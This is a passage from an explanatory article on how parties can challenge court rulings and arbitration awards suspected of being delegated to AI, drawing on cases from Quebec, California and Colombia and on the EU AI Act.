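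SB 574 contains no specific penalty for an arbitrator who delegates her decision. California will have a procedure for ethics complaints against arbitrators and firms that join a voluntary certification scheme, but it is unclear whether illegal delegation would count as an ethical breach. The person complaining would also need some sign that the arbitrator had delegated the decision.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators can examine a supplier's system without waiting for a suspicious judgment, but they may not interfere with judicial work. A fine would not reopen a case affected by a faulty summary, so the losing party would still have to appeal.

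### Challenging a decision over alleged delegation

On an ordinary appeal, it may not matter whether AI caused an error, because the losing party can directly challenge a judge's mistake, such as ignoring an important document or citing an invented case. But courts in many countries will not overturn an arbitration award simply because the arbitrator got the facts or law wrong, so a party may need to prove that the arbitrator gave up her role as decision-maker.

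A Quebec case shows that such a challenge can succeed. *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Tribune, reports that the Superior Court annulled an August 2025 arbitration award in a dispute between a group of care providers and Santé Québec, the public health agency. The legal authorities in the award did not exist, and AI had probably generated them. Judge Martin Sheehan ruled that an arbitrator cannot delegate his power to decide to another person, let alone to a language model.

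The invented authorities made delegation easier to prove here than in most cases. If the AI had cited real cases and reached the same result, the award might have looked normal. As models invent fewer sources, parties will lose the most obvious evidence of delegation, even if arbitrators start to delegate more.

*LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how little evidence of AI use a party may otherwise have. In April 2025 John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award that had gone against him in a consumer dispute with Valve, a video game company, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. His petition cited the speed of the award, a remark by the arbitrator about using ChatGPT for another piece of writing, and facts in the award that he said were untrue or had no basis in the evidence.

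US federal law allows a court to set aside an award if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, and LaPaglia argued that delegation to AI met this test. The petition quoted a ChatGPT response that AI had probably written one of the passages, which is poor evidence because chatbots cannot reliably identify machine-written text. The unsupported facts are a better reason for concern, but a human in a hurry can also get facts wrong. As of October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the arbitrator delegated the decision.

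A reviewing court has much more evidence to examine when an adjudicator discloses what she asked the AI. In 2023 a Colombian judge used ChatGPT in a case about whether an autistic child's family had to pay medical fees, and he included his questions and the answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024 and found that the AI had not replaced him, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting it.

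The order of events decided the issue, and in most cases nobody outside the judge's office could establish it. A dated record of the judge's own analysis, like the one in Quebec's checklist, would provide evidence of that order. But courts usually keep a judge's deliberations secret, so the parties could not simply demand to see the record. A court could let an independent reviewer inspect it when a party has good reason to suspect delegation, without showing the judge's notes to either side.
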